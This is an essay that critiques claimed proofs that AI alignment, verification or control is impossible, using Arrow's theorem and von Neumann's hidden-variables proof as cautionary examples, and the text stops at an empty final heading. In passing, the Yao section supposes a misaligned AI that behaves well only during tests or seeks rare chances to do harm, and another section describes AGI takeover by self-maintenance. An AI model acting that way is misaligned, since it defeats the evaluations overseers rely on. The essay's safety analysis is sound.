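When three voters rank options A, B and C, two can prefer A to B, two B to C, and two C to A. Whichever option wins, a majority would prefer a different one. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Three voters can rank three options in 216 combinations, and 12 of them produce a cycle.

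Arrow showed that the difficulty isn't peculiar to majority voting. He proved that when there are at least three options, no rule for producing a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- **Any rankings:** the rule works whatever rankings the voters submit.
- **Coherence:** if the group ranks A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C. If it ties A with B and B with C, it ties A with C.
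- **Unanimity:** if every voter ranks A above B, so does the group.
- **Independence:** the group's ranking of A against B depends only on how each voter ranks A against B, and not on where they put C.
- **No dictator:** no voter gets their way on every pair of options regardless of what the others want.

The full proof is fairly long, but a short one works for three voters if the rule must also treat all voters alike and all options alike. By independence, the rule must then handle every two-to-one split the same way. The rankings in the table produce a cycle if the larger side always wins, and a cycle in the other direction if the smaller side always wins. The only other possibility is that every two-to-one split is a tie.

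Now suppose the three voters rank the options ABC, ACB and CAB. They split two to one over A and C, and also over C and B, so the group ties A with C and C with B. Coherence then requires a tie between A and B, which violates unanimity because all three voters prefer A to B.

Most real voting methods violate independence. In first-past-the-post elections, a minor candidate can take enough votes from one leading candidate to make the other win. The Borda count, which with three options gives two points for a first place and one for a second, has a similar problem. Suppose three voters rank the options ABC and two rank them BCA. B wins by 7 points to A's 6. If the last two voters move C to the bottom, making their ranking BAC, A wins by 8 points to 7, even though no voter has changed how they rank A against B.

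Runoff systems that eliminate the weakest candidate also violate independence. Comparing the options in pairs by majority vote satisfies independence but can produce an incoherent ranking.

Another way out is to drop the requirement that the rule work for every set of rankings. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting produces no cycles if the options lie along a line, as tax rates do, and every voter prefers the closer of any two options on the same side of their favourite. Nobody then ranks the middle of three options last. In the cycle above, each option is somebody's last choice, so the options cannot be arranged along such a line. The legal process put the options in the Shoshone plan in an order, which helped in the same way.

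Some methods ask voters to score the options instead of ranking them. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply directly to these methods, because scores contain more information than rankings. But the same difficulty arises if voters adjust their scores to the options available, for example by always giving their favorite among them the top score.

Brcic and Yampolskiy aptly classify Arrow's theorem as a trade-off. With three or more options, no voting rule can meet all five of the theorem's conditions, though a rule can meet any four.

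### Von Neumann and hidden variables

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probability of each result of a measurement. Some physicists hoped that particles have further properties, called hidden variables, that determine each result in advance. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that many people took to rule out such variables.

In quantum mechanics, the average of the sum of two quantities equals the sum of their averages, even if nobody can measure both at once. Von Neumann assumed in his proof that this also holds for hypothetical states in which hidden variables fix every result. In such a state each quantity has only one possible value, which is also its average, so under his assumption the value of the sum must equal the sum of the values.

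Mermin (1993), in *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell*, uses the spin of an electron to show that the values of two quantities don't always add up to the value of their sum. In suitable units, measuring an electron's spin along any direction gives +1 or −1. The sum of the spins along two perpendicular directions, *x* and *y*, is √2 times the spin along the diagonal between them, so measuring the sum gives √2 or −√2. But two numbers that are each +1 or −1 can only add up to 2, 0 or −2.

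The contradiction does follow, but there was no good reason to make the assumption. Bell (1966) points out in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics* that measuring the sum takes a separate experiment, with a magnet in a third orientation. The result need not be the sum of what the other two experiments would have given. A hidden-variable theory only has to reproduce the correct averages.

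Bell proved this by constructing a small theory that does so for a single spinning particle. Each particle has a hidden number *λ*, equally likely to be anywhere between −½ and ½. Suppose an experimenter prepares many particles with spin +1 along the diagonal at 45° to both *x* and *y*. In Bell's theory, a measurement along *x* or *y* gives +1 if *λ* is above −½ cos 45°, or about −0.354, and −1 otherwise.

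| | Share of particles | Spin along *x* | Spin along *y* | *x* and *y* results added | Measured sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *λ* above −0.354 | 85.4% | +1 | +1 | 2 | 1.414 |
| *λ* below −0.354 | 14.6% | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1.414 |
| Average | | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1.414 | 1.414 |

The last two columns never agree for an individual particle, but their averages do, as quantum mechanics requires.

Grete Hermann, a German mathematician and philosopher, had made the same objection in 1935. *Homer nodded* (Mermin and Schack, 2018) translates her statement that the proof "stands or falls with this assumption". She accepted the rule for the groups of particles that quantum mechanics describes, but saw no reason for it to hold for smaller groups picked out by some new feature. Assuming that it does means assuming that no such feature affects the results, which is what von Neumann was supposed to prove.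 According to Mermin, physicists seem to have ignored her entirely.

In 1952 David Bohm published a much more complete counterexample. In Bohm's theory particles always have definite positions and a wave guides their motion, yet the theory makes the same predictions as quantum mechanics. Golub and Lamoreaux (2024), in *Hidden Variables*, recall that Pauli dismissed it as an "uncashable check" because no experiment could distinguish it from the ordinary theory. This is a reasonable complaint about its usefulness, but a counterexample only has to be consistent and fit the evidence. Some physicists continued to trust the proof. Bell quotes Josef Jauch and Constantin Piron, who in 1963 called the proof a "rather decisive answer".

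Bell also found an improved proof that assumes the sum rule only for quantities that people can measure together. He then criticised his own proof for its hidden premise that a result doesn't depend on what else the experimenter measures at the same time. In Bohm's theory, distant particles also affect each other instantly. Bell's better-known theorem, published in 1964, showed that any hidden-variable theory must have some such feature to match quantum mechanics.

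More recently, several writers have defended von Neumann. Bub (2010) argues in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof* that von Neumann used the sum rule to *define* the sum of two quantities that cannot be measured together. On this reading, he proved only that hidden variables are incompatible with the way quantum mechanics represents physical quantities, as mathematical objects called operators. Bohm's theory is consistent with this conclusion. In one of Bohm's examples, a particle is at rest in a box until a measurement of its momentum sets it moving, so the measured momentum is not the momentum it had before.

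In *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, Dieks (2018) adds that von Neumann never claimed to exclude every hidden-variable theory and thought it an exaggeration to say his proof had put an end to causality. *von Neumann's Theorem Revisited* (2021) also sides with Bub and Dieks. Golub and Lamoreaux suggest that a mistranslation may have added to the confusion, since the English edition has "prove" where the German has *prüfen*, which means "examine". But this can't explain Hermann's objection if she read the original, as they think likely.

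Mermin and Schack reply that another of von Neumann's assumptions already defines such sums by adding the operators. The rule about averages is then a further assumption, and a theory can drop it for individual particles without changing any quantum prediction. This answer is convincing because Bell's small theory does exactly that. Von Neumann also wrote that quantum mechanics "would have to be objectively false" for a non-statistical description to be possible. Bub and Dieks take him to have meant only its use of operators, but others understandably took him to mean its predictions.

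The theorem itself forbids only hidden-variable theories in which the definite values of physical quantities add up in the same way as their operators.

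## Proofs that AI cannot be aligned or verified

Many physicists thought von Neumann's theorem ruled out far more than it did, and theorems about AI are easy to misread in the same way. Over the past decade, researchers have used Rice's theorem, Arrow's theorem and similar results to argue that nobody can align AI, or even check whether an AI system is aligned. A result of this kind might establish any of the following:

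- Nobody can have a perfect guarantee that an AI system is safe.
- No general method can align or check every AI system.
- No safe AI system can exist.

Alignment would be impossible only if no safe system could exist, and that is much the hardest of these claims to prove.

### Claims with and without proofs

Brcic and Yampolskiy sort impossibility results by the mechanism behind them. Rice's theorem, for example, is about the limits of deduction, and Arrow's is about trade-offs. Other results arise because the same evidence fits several explanations. If a grandfather loses at chess to a six-year-old, he may be a bad player or he may have wanted the child to win, and an observer can't tell which from his moves. An AI that learns what people want by watching them has the same problem. Brcic and Yampolskiy cite a proof that even a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to separate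 people's aims from their mistakes. The AI can still learn if its developers build in some assumptions about people, as people do themselves when they guess that the grandfather was being kind.

The survey also records which claims have proofs. Here are its verdicts on some of the boldest.

| Claim about advanced AI | Verdict on the proof |
|---|---|
| Nobody can verify the behaviour of every program | Proved |
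| Nobody can always recognise in advance that an AI will do harm | Proved |
| Nobody can predict exactly what a superhuman AI will do | Proved, but with doubts about the definition of "superhuman" |
| Nobody can safely stay in control of a superior intelligence | Proved only under degenerate conditions |
| Nobody can always switch an AI off | Not proved, except under limited assumptions |
| Nobody can always explain an AI's decisions both accurately and comprehensibly | Not proved, and treats an explanation as a formal proof |

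Brcic and Yampolskiy warn that some of the theorems they collected have implicit assumptions that limit their use. They conclude that the results about deduction rule out only 100 per cent guarantees.

Yampolskiy's proof that AI can't be controlled covers only explicit control, in which an AI carries out orders literally, and it uses orders that refer to themselves. If the order is "Disobey this order", nothing the AI does counts as carrying it out. According to the survey, which Yampolskiy co-wrote, the same proof applies to people, and even to a person's control over themselves. The proof therefore doesn't rule out useful control, since hospitals and orchestras manage well enough with people who can't obey paradoxical orders. The survey leaves open whether anyone can control an AI that uses common sense or works out what people mean. A commenter in the online discussion *Is AI Alignment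 Impossible?* similarly argues that Yampolskiy's versions of control may be impossible while AI that makes the future much better is still possible.

### Checking every program

The best-supported claim in the table is that nobody can verify every program. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, explain why, and make the verifier's task as easy as they can. They assume that somebody has already written a judge, a program that correctly decides whether any given output is acceptable for any given input. An AI is aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input. Even so, no verifier can tell which AI programs are aligned:

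1. Suppose that a verifier *V* always gives the right answer, whatever program it examines.
2. Write a program *M* that contains *V* and a copy of its own code. When *M* receives an input, it first runs *V* on itself.
3. If *V* classifies *M* as aligned, *M* produces an output that the judge rejects. If *V* classifies it as misaligned, *M* produces an output that the judge accepts.
4. *V* is wrong about *M* in both cases, so *V* can't exist.

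This argument applies Rice's theorem to alignment. It rules out a verification method that works for every AI, but leaves open whether a particular AI can be checked, and nobody needs to build *M*.

Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building AI out of parts already proved aligned, and combining them only in ways that preserve the property. They start with halting. A neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it always halts. If its input is *L* bits long, a computer could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs and run the judge on each output. This is infeasible for a 1,000-bit input, which has about 10³⁰¹ possible values. Instead, the system can run the judge on each output as it is produced and replace any rejected output with one known to be acceptable, such as a refusal. This makes the whole system aligned by construction, whatever the network does.

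The guarantee can fail if a network runs in a loop, as it does in an AI agent, because the loop may never finish and the judge would then have no final output to examine. Melo and colleagues propose limiting the number of steps, or designing the system so that it always ends in one of about 32 final states, few enough for specialists to study each one.

The weak point is the judge, because anyone who could write a program that recognises every acceptable output would already have solved much of the alignment problem. Melo and colleagues agree that defining the judge is the main difficulty. A system also needs an acceptable fallback in every situation, which is harder to find for a car at full speed on a motorway than for a chatbot that can refuse to answer. Two programs that always halt will still halt when one runs after the other, but many other safety properties can be lost when systems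 are combined. For example, two machines that each dispense a safe dose of paracetamol can together dispense an overdose.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that an AI guaranteed to halt may still be misaligned, and that checking it may take too long. They still answer the argument from Rice's theorem by constructing a class of systems that are provably aligned by the judge's standard.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

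Gumbau Mezquita replies that this works only for a fixed system. An AGI that kept rewriting itself would need a guarantee covering every finite machine it might become. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure, so Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can provide such a guarantee.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that no single method can decide all such statements, but some of them are easy to prove. For example, Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor provably stops however large the numbers are, so nobody has to test it on every size of computer. A developer needs a proof for only one design, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

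The main new result in Gumbau Mezquita's paper is about self-modification. Take a rule that turns each program into its next version. For any rule that meets certain conditions, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the change will leave its safety status as it was. This is correct, and follows from Rice's theorem. Gumbau Mezquita draws two further conclusions from it:

- Even if we know that the present version is safe, no algorithm can tell us whether the next one will be.
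- An algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and such a system is no longer general.

Neither conclusion follows. The paper's own example of a suitable rule is a counterexample to the claim about the next version. In that example a program is "safe" if it gives an answer for every input, and the rule keeps the program's answer for input 0 but makes it run forever on all other inputs. Anyone who knows this rule can predict that the next version will be unsafe. The theorem holds only because it also covers programs whose present safety is unknown. (The prediction really is impossible for some other rules.)

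The claim about lasting safety fails too. Suppose "safe" means giving an even number for every input, and a rule produces each new version of a program by adding 2 to all of the current version's outputs. The one exception is that if the current version outputs 0 for input 0, the next version outputs 1 for every input. This rule meets all the theorem's conditions. A program that starts by outputting 2 for every input will next output 4, then 6, and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, and it is easy to prove that it will always be safe.

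Gumbau Mezquita says that the result doesn't show that self-modifying systems are unsafe, and that it may not apply if developers restrict which modifications a system can make. For example, they could let an AI adopt a new version only with a machine-checked proof that the version is safe. This would block some safe changes that are hard to prove safe, but that is a much smaller loss than giving up generality.

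The paper also argues that using one AGI to check another doesn't help, because a supervisor able to check an AGI must be an AGI itself and would need its own supervisor. But checking is often much easier than doing. Lean's small kernel could never have found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, yet it can check every step of the proof Alpöge produced with Claude. A simple checker can check a very capable system if the system has to supply the proof.

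### Small errors in "The Alignment Trap"

Verifying that an AI is safe may take too long even when it is possible in principle. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) calls alignment through machine learning a logical contradiction and offers five groups of theorems in support, one of them about the time verification takes.

The basic theorem about verification is sound. For any logical formula with true-or-false variables, one can build an AI that takes values for those variables as input and behaves safely exactly when they make the formula true. This AI is safe for every input exactly when the formula is always true. Computer scientists know of no fast method that can check this for every formula, and most think there isn't one. If they are right, no fast method can verify perfect safety for every AI. This is a worst-case result, so particular systems may still be easy to check.

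Yao's claim that the barrier survives when we tolerate small errors matters because engineers usually accept some small risk. The paper measures error as the share of inputs for which an AI behaves unsafely. With *m* bits there are 2ᵐ possible inputs, so a single unsafe input gives an error rate of 1/2ᵐ. The proof works only for tolerances smaller than this, which don't allow even one unsafe input and so are the same as zero tolerance in practice.

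Yao considers an error rate of one in a billion necessary for high-stakes uses, and writes that for any sufficiently complex system this rate "falls squarely within this intractable region". The table shows that it falls outside that region.

| Bits of input | Possible inputs | Unsafe inputs allowed at one in a billion | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0 | Yes |
| 29 | 537 million | 0 | Yes |
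| 30 | 1.07 billion | 1 | No |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | about 10²¹ | No |

The theorem stops applying as systems become more complex. Where it does apply, there are so few inputs that a computer could usually try them all.

For larger systems, testers can use random samples. If an AI behaves safely on three billion randomly chosen inputs, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below one in a billion, however many possible inputs there are. It can still be very hard to tell an error rate just above an acceptable limit from one just below it, but a developer can avoid this by aiming well below the limit.

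Yao reasonably replies that average behaviour is the wrong thing to measure. A capable but misaligned AI might look for the rare situations in which it can do harm, or behave well only during tests, so random samples would be misleading. But Yao's own measure of error would be misleading too, because it counts unsafe inputs regardless of how likely anyone is to seek them out. Yao also calculates that an AI making 1,000 decisions a second, with an error rate of one in a billion, would make an error about every 11.6 days. If every error were a catastrophe, that would be far too often. This is a good reason to demand very low error rates, but it doesn't show that they are unattainable.

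Yao's other theorems have worse problems. According to one of them, safe systems are infinitely rare, so a network with randomly chosen parameters has no chance of being safe. The proof takes a safe network and changes its parameters until it becomes unsafe. It then assumes that an arbitrarily small change would be enough, which is false for any network with a safety margin. Similarly, a bridge that has to carry 10 tonnes and can carry 15 will still be safe if someone loosens a bolt very slightly.

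To extend this theorem to systems with small errors, Yao assumes that every system that meets a loose standard also meets a stricter one, when only the reverse is true. The paper's own experiment also contradicts the result. Yao generated 50,000 simple decision rules at random, and 186 of them (0.372 per cent) had a hazard probability below 1 per cent. If such rules were infinitely rare, none should have turned up.

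Yao also counts all the possible yes-or-no behaviours of a system and assumes that only one of them is safe. With 10 bits of input, that makes the safe share about one in 10³⁰⁸. But only one of those behaviours correctly identifies the prime numbers below 1,024, and any programmer can write a program that does so. Programmers don't pick behaviours at random, and training doesn't either. A further theorem says that training will almost never arrive at a safe system, but its proof assumes as an axiom that safe systems are extremely rare.

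Yao relies most on an argument the paper calls the Enumeration Paradox. We use machine learning because we can't write down all the rules for complex behaviour, but according to Yao we would need to know all those rules to produce the examples that make an AI safe. This argument also proves too much, because it would mean that networks can't learn to recognise cats. Nobody can write exact rules for recognising a cat, but people can label photographs of cats, and networks learn from the labels.

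Only the proof about verification survives. It leaves open whether safe systems exist, and whether developers can verify the particular ones they build.

### When values conflict

Even with unlimited computing power, developers would have to decide what an AI should aim for, and some theorems show that attractive principles conflict. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) mentions Arrow's theorem but concedes that its constraints may not apply to AI. Eckersley bases the argument instead on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people.

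The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several impossibility theorems in this field. The example below follows the simplest one that Eckersley describes. In it, a welfare level of 100 means an excellent life, and levels 1 to 3 mean lives barely worth living.

| Population | People and welfare | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 | |
| B | 1,000 people at 101 and 99,000 at 1 | At least as good as A, because the original people are better off and the extra lives are worth living |
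| C | 100,000 people at 2 | At least as good as B, because it has the same total welfare, shared equally |
| D | 100,000 people at 3 | Better than C, because everyone is better off |

So D is better than A. But many people also think that a population of people with excellent lives is at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living, which makes A at least as good as D. Each of the four comparisons rests on a plausible principle, but no ranking can satisfy all four principles.

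An AI that ranks every outcome must therefore violate at least one of these principles. The same is true of a person or a health service, because the theorem is not specific to machines. Some philosophers accept that D is better than A. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into an AI while people disagree so much about it, and prefers that the AI be uncertain.

One way to do this is to let the AI leave some comparisons undecided. It has to leave at least two of the four undecided, because any three imply the opposite of the fourth. Another way is to give each comparison a probability. Every ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 100 per cent, and at least one principle has a 25 per cent or greater chance of being violated. For a cycle of *n* comparisons, at least one principle has a chance of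 1/*n* or more.

An AI that is uncertain about its goals still has to act. It could ask a person or look for an option that is clearly better, though Eckersley admits that none of the available strategies is ideal. The paper also suggests that such an AI would be less likely to take power away from people, but this is only a conjecture.

The theorem rules out perfect agreement with all our moral intuitions, which no human institution has achieved either. If an AI need not satisfy every principle, the contradiction disappears. An AI that helps with tax returns doesn't have to rank populations, but Eckersley is right that systems for allocating medical care already make similar trade-offs on a smaller scale.

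### Großmann's three claims

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) combines the problem of conflicting values with the results about verification. It claims that alignment isn't well defined, that it isn't solvable once defined, and that solving it wouldn't be enough to keep society safe.

Part of the case against a clear definition of alignment is that hindsight can change whether an AI counts as aligned. Suppose an AI had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000. People would reasonably have called the AI aligned. If transformers later did serious damage, someone who judged by consequences would have to call the same AI misaligned. Großmann recommends judging a system by a target fixed in advance, but people disagree about what the target should be, and their views change. AI may change those views, for example by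 getting people used to machines that make decisions on their own.

These difficulties are real, but a vague goal can still be attainable. Doctors cure people even though they have no exact definition of health and ideas about it have changed a good deal. Likewise, a developer can make a system that avoids the many outcomes nearly everyone rejects.

Großmann's claim that alignment isn't solvable is more modest in the paper's text than in its title. Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions, and that worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify, but denies that anyone can reliably guarantee alignment across the open-ended conditions in which people use AI. This rules out a perfect guarantee and a general method, but it doesn't rule out a safe system.

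Großmann adds that even rare failures matter at scale. If a billion people each use a system once a day and it fails once in a million uses, it will fail 1,000 times a day. That would be tolerable if each failure produced a wrong recipe, but not if each produced a new weapon.

The claim that alignment isn't sufficient is about groups of AI systems. Großmann cites an experiment with models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic uses for Claude. Organisations of these models achieved business goals more effectively than single models did but scored worse on ethics. Großmann notes that neither this study nor similar ones established that the individual models were perfectly aligned. The experiment is therefore a reason to test groups of AI systems as well as single ones, but it doesn't show that alignment is impossible.

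### Whether control can last

Remmelt Ellen and the philosopher Forrest Landry go further than any of these papers. They argue that an AGI able to maintain itself would eventually kill everyone, even if its developers aligned it at the start. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, which summarizes Landry's work for general readers, calls any external form of long-term alignment "strictly impossible".

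Ellen sets out the argument in *The Control Problem*, and *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* summarises it in a version that Ellen helped to edit. It has five main steps:

1. Hardware wears out, so an AGI that maintains itself must keep making new parts. It is a changing population of hardware and code.
2. Some parts have side effects that help to produce more parts like them. These parts become more common, as in natural selection, whatever goals the AGI has.
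3. Machines and people need different conditions. Computer chips don't need oxygen, for example, and making them takes heat and chemicals that would kill a person.
4. The AGI can detect and correct only a small share of its parts' effects. Monitoring them takes more parts, which have effects of their own.
5. Selection therefore gradually changes the Earth to suit machines, until people can no longer live on it.

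Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years. If the argument worked, no AGI could stay safe. Ellen compares the search for a safe AGI to the search for perpetual motion.

The comparison with perpetual motion is a poor one. Conservation of energy rules out a perpetual motion wheel whatever its design, while Ellen and Landry's conclusion depends on quantities that nobody has measured, such as how strong the selection would be and how much control people's survival requires. Ellen recognises that the question is whether the available control is at least as great as the control needed. Showing that an AGI can't control everything doesn't answer that question, because partial control can be enough, as when a thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking every molecule of air.

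Living bodies are a useful test of the fourth and fifth steps. Their cells mutate, and selection favours cells that multiply at the body's expense, which is how cancer begins. Critics have pointed out that immune systems hold such cells back, though not perfectly. Elephants have far more cells than people but don't seem to get more cancer, so a larger system isn't always harder to control. But cancer still kills many people, and an AGI would have to stay safe for much longer than a human lifetime.

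Some alignment researchers reply that an aligned AGI would notice the danger and design itself to avoid it, using error-correcting codes to stop its programs from changing. Ellen answers that this assumes the ability in dispute, and that correcting errors in stored code doesn't prevent the code from having harmful effects in the world. The answer about error correction is good. But Ellen also puts the burden of proof on those who think AGI can be safe, which is sensible when deciding whether to build it but not when judging whether Ellen and Landry have proved that it can't be safe, since that claim is theirs to prove.

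A commenter on *Designing for perpetual control* objects that humanity is also a population that keeps learning and changing, so the same logic should apply to our control of ourselves. This is only partly right, because people share the same biological needs and the argument depends on machines having different ones. Someone replying to *The Control Problem* asks where the promised logical necessity is, since the machines could use the rest of the solar system. The same person thinks it is worth asking what machines' physical needs imply about their long-run behaviour, but that the claim of impossibility detracts from this. That seems fair, since Ellen and Landry have described how an aligned AGI might become dangerous but haven't shown that it must.

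### A prize for a proof

The post *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite* proposes a prize of perhaps $10 million for a proof that alignment is impossible. The title refers to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists calculated before the first nuclear test whether the explosion would set the atmosphere on fire. According to the post, a clear proof would greatly strengthen the case for regulating AI companies, and a failed search might still produce useful ideas about alignment.

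One reader asked what it would mean for alignment to be impossible, since people who want good outcomes already exist, so some arrangement of matter can produce a mind that wants them. Another expected companies to reply that the proof's assumptions didn't apply to their systems. A third argued that the prize should also reward a proof that alignment is possible, and the author agreed.

In the discussion, the author said the aim was to prove that nobody could *guarantee* alignment as AI became more intelligent. One reader replied that developers need only one aligned AI, so they don't need a tester that works for every AI, and a theorem like Turing's wouldn't stop them from finding that one. To stop them, a theorem would have to show that nobody can prove even a single capable AI aligned, and the reader knew of no result like that for any problem.

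Even under such a theorem, a company could be 99.9 per cent certain of keeping control of a superintelligence. The remaining one-in-a-thousand chance of losing control may be a very good reason not to build it, but people can reach that conclusion without a proof that alignment is impossible.

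## What the failed arguments share, and how to weigh a new one

People who argue that alignment is impossible use a kind of argument with a long and mixed record. The table lists the main cases and shows which part of each argument, if any, failed.

| Argument | What it ruled out | Premise that carried it | Outcome | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeConte, 1888 | A machine that lifts itself and a person | No machine will outdo a bird | The Wrights flew in 1903 | Linking premise |
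| Newcomb, 1901–03 | Human flight by known means | A large machine flies no faster than a small one | The Wrights flew in 1903 | Linking premise |
| *New York Times*, 1920 | Thrust in a vacuum | A rocket needs air to push against | Goddard had shown otherwise in 1916 | Deduction |
| Energy argument against spaceflight, 1920s–30s | Leaving the earth on chemical fuel | Each gram of fuel must itself escape | Luna 1 escaped in 1959 | Linking premise |
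| Poe, 1836 | Machine chess | A machine follows one fixed sequence | A machine played a chess ending by 1914 | Linking premise |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Major progress at chess by digital computers | Good play takes human-like judgement | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 | Linking premise |
| Lucas, 1961 | A machine that fully models a mind | People can know they are consistent | No performance could settle it | Premise unproved |
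| Bender and Koller, 2020 | Learning meaning from text alone | Text lacks what the learner needs | GPT-3 did the sums; the claim about meaning is unsettled | Linking premise, for the sums |
| Van Rooij and colleagues, 2024 | Learning human-like behaviour in a practical time | Human behaviour is among the hardest data to learn | Nobody has shown that it is | Linking premise unproved |
| Senior, 1837 | Profit on a 10½-hour day | Costs don't fall with hours | Mills prospered on ten hours | Linking premise |
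| Wages fund | Unions raising wages in general | Employers' spending on wages is fixed | Mill withdrew it in 1869 | Linking premise |
| Say's law applied to machines | Lasting unemployment from machines | New demand always needs human workers | Mostly right so far; AGI would be the real test | Linking premise unproved |
| Mises, 1920 | Rational planning without markets for capital goods | Only markets can value such goods | Shadow prices can too, though Soviet planning was wasteful | Linking premise |
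| Von Neumann, 1932 | Hidden variables | Individual results add up as averages do | Bohm built a counterexample in 1952 | Linking premise |
| Yao, 2025 | Fast checks that an AI's errors are very rare | One error in a billion is as hard to exclude as any error | Random tests can usually do it | Deduction |
| Conservation of energy | Perpetual motion | Every force conserves energy | Stands | Nothing |
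| Wantzel, 1837 | Trisecting every angle | Only a compass and unmarked straightedge | Stands | Nothing |
| Turing, 1936 | One program that solves the halting problem for all programs | "Program" covers everything a computer can do | Stands | Nothing |
| Arrow, 1951 | A voting rule that meets five conditions | Voters submit rankings | Stands | Nothing |

The deduction failed in only two cases. Most of the other authors reasoned well enough from a description that left something out.

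### Five recurring faults

The most common mistake is to assume that one known method is the only possible one. Poe pictured a machine that worked like a music box, and Dreyfus pictured a program that searched without good judgement. Both were largely right about the machines they had in mind.

LeConte inferred from birds that nothing much over fifty pounds could fly, which assumed that a limit on animals also applied to machines. The same reasoning would have ruled out locomotives, which by 1888 pulled a hundred tons at forty miles an hour every day, though no animal had ever done so.

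Senior and the defenders of the wages fund assumed that a quantity was fixed when it could change, as Newcomb did with the speed of his flying machine. When a new argument depends on a fixed quantity, it helps to ask what would stop that quantity from changing.

Some writers treat the worst case as typical, for example by inferring from Rice's theorem that nobody can check any AI. Gumbau Mezquita argues similarly from Gödel's theorem that any framework strong enough to reason about an AGI will leave some true safety properties unprovable. But a developer needs a proof for only one design.

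Finally, people redefine the task after a machine succeeds. After Deep Blue's victory, for example, many decided that chess had never required thought. This makes the track record unreliable, because a different claim replaces the failed prediction. Sceptics can avoid this by writing down beforehand what result would change their minds.

### Why some results have lasted

Wantzel's proof covers every possible sequence of straightedge and compass steps. Conservation of energy likewise covers every possible wheel, Turing's proof covers every possible program, and Arrow's covers every possible voting rule based on rankings. All four arguments therefore apply to methods that nobody has thought of yet, while LeConte and Dreyfus had considered only the methods they knew.

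The lasting results are also narrow. Wantzel's theorem, for example, applies only to constructions with specified tools, so it has no linking premise that could fail. Conservation of energy depends on a premise about the world, but physicists have tested that premise since the 1840s.

### What to do with a proof of impossibility

Lipton advises in *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?* that if no method of type X can solve a problem, people should look carefully at methods outside X. A commenter gives the example of sorting. Any method that compares pairs needs at least 18 million comparisons to sort some batches of a million exam papers. But a clerk can sort the papers into 101 piles by their marks out of 100, without comparing any two papers.

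Lipton's examples from cryptography are more worrying because people rely on those impossibility proofs for security. In 1984 Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard proposed a way to exchange secret keys that would be unbreakable if quantum mechanics is correct. The proof did not account for the fact that some light sources meant to emit single photons occasionally emit several, which gives an eavesdropper a way to learn about the key.

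Dardashti similarly calls no-go theorems "go theorems", at least at first, because they show which assumptions a physicist might change. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that the symmetries of space and time can't combine with the internal symmetries of particles, except trivially. Most physicists gave up trying to combine them. But the proof assumed that symmetries form a mathematical structure called a Lie algebra, and in the early 1970s three groups used a more general structure to combine them, which resulted in supersymmetry. None of the three groups was trying to get round the theorem, and their first papers don't mention it. Giving up was therefore premature, but the case is poor evidence that no-go theorems lead physicists to the assumption they need to change.

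*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis on trustworthy AI, goes further and treats every impossibility result it covers as a design specification. Its model is Arrow's theorem, which lets designers of voting rules deliberately choose which condition to relax. This approach works well for trade-offs but is less useful for perpetual motion, since inventors can't relax the conservation of energy.

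Newcomb warned against the opposite mistake in *Is the Airship Coming?*, where he denied that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" is a sound inference, particularly for a wonder that people have long sought and never found. He was right about the logic, but when he applied it to the aeroplane he gave too much weight to the long search. Two thousand years of failure to trisect the angle was some evidence that it was impossible, because geometers had their straightedge and compass from the start. Would-be aviators had no light engines until the 1890s, so centuries of earlier failure were little evidence of what they could do with one.

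Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, asked in 2013 for cases of mistaken pessimism that had been reasonable at the time. He didn't count the aeroplane, because he thought the sceptics had made up their pessimism. His own example was Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age. Kelvin calculated that the best energy source then known, the Sun's contraction under its own gravity, could have kept it shining for only tens of millions of years. The real source is nuclear fusion, which nobody could have worked out from the physics of the 1860s.

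*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites Kelvin's similar estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which took no account of heat from radioactivity. That example is weaker because in 1895 the engineer John Perry showed, without any new physics, that the Earth could be far older if heat moved more easily through its interior.

People who answered Yudkowsky offered several more candidates:

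- Physicists in the 1930s calculated that heat would destroy the order of a crystal one atom thick. In 2004 Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated graphene, which is exactly that. The calculation holds for a free, flat sheet of unlimited size, while real sheets are small and usually rest on something.
- Geologists rejected continental drift partly because Alfred Wegener's proposed forces were far too weak to push continents through the ocean floor. They were right about the forces, but the continents move along with the plates beneath them.
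- Astronomers argued that the Earth can't orbit the Sun, because the stars would seem to shift during the year. They do shift, but by less than a thousandth of a degree, and nobody measured it until 1838.

Kelvin's argument about the Sun and the argument against graphene are the best of these. Wegener's critics had refuted only one mechanism for continental drift, and they still had to explain the matching rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Kelvin's case shows that any checklist has limits, since asking about hidden premises would not have told him about fusion.

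### How to draw a fair sample

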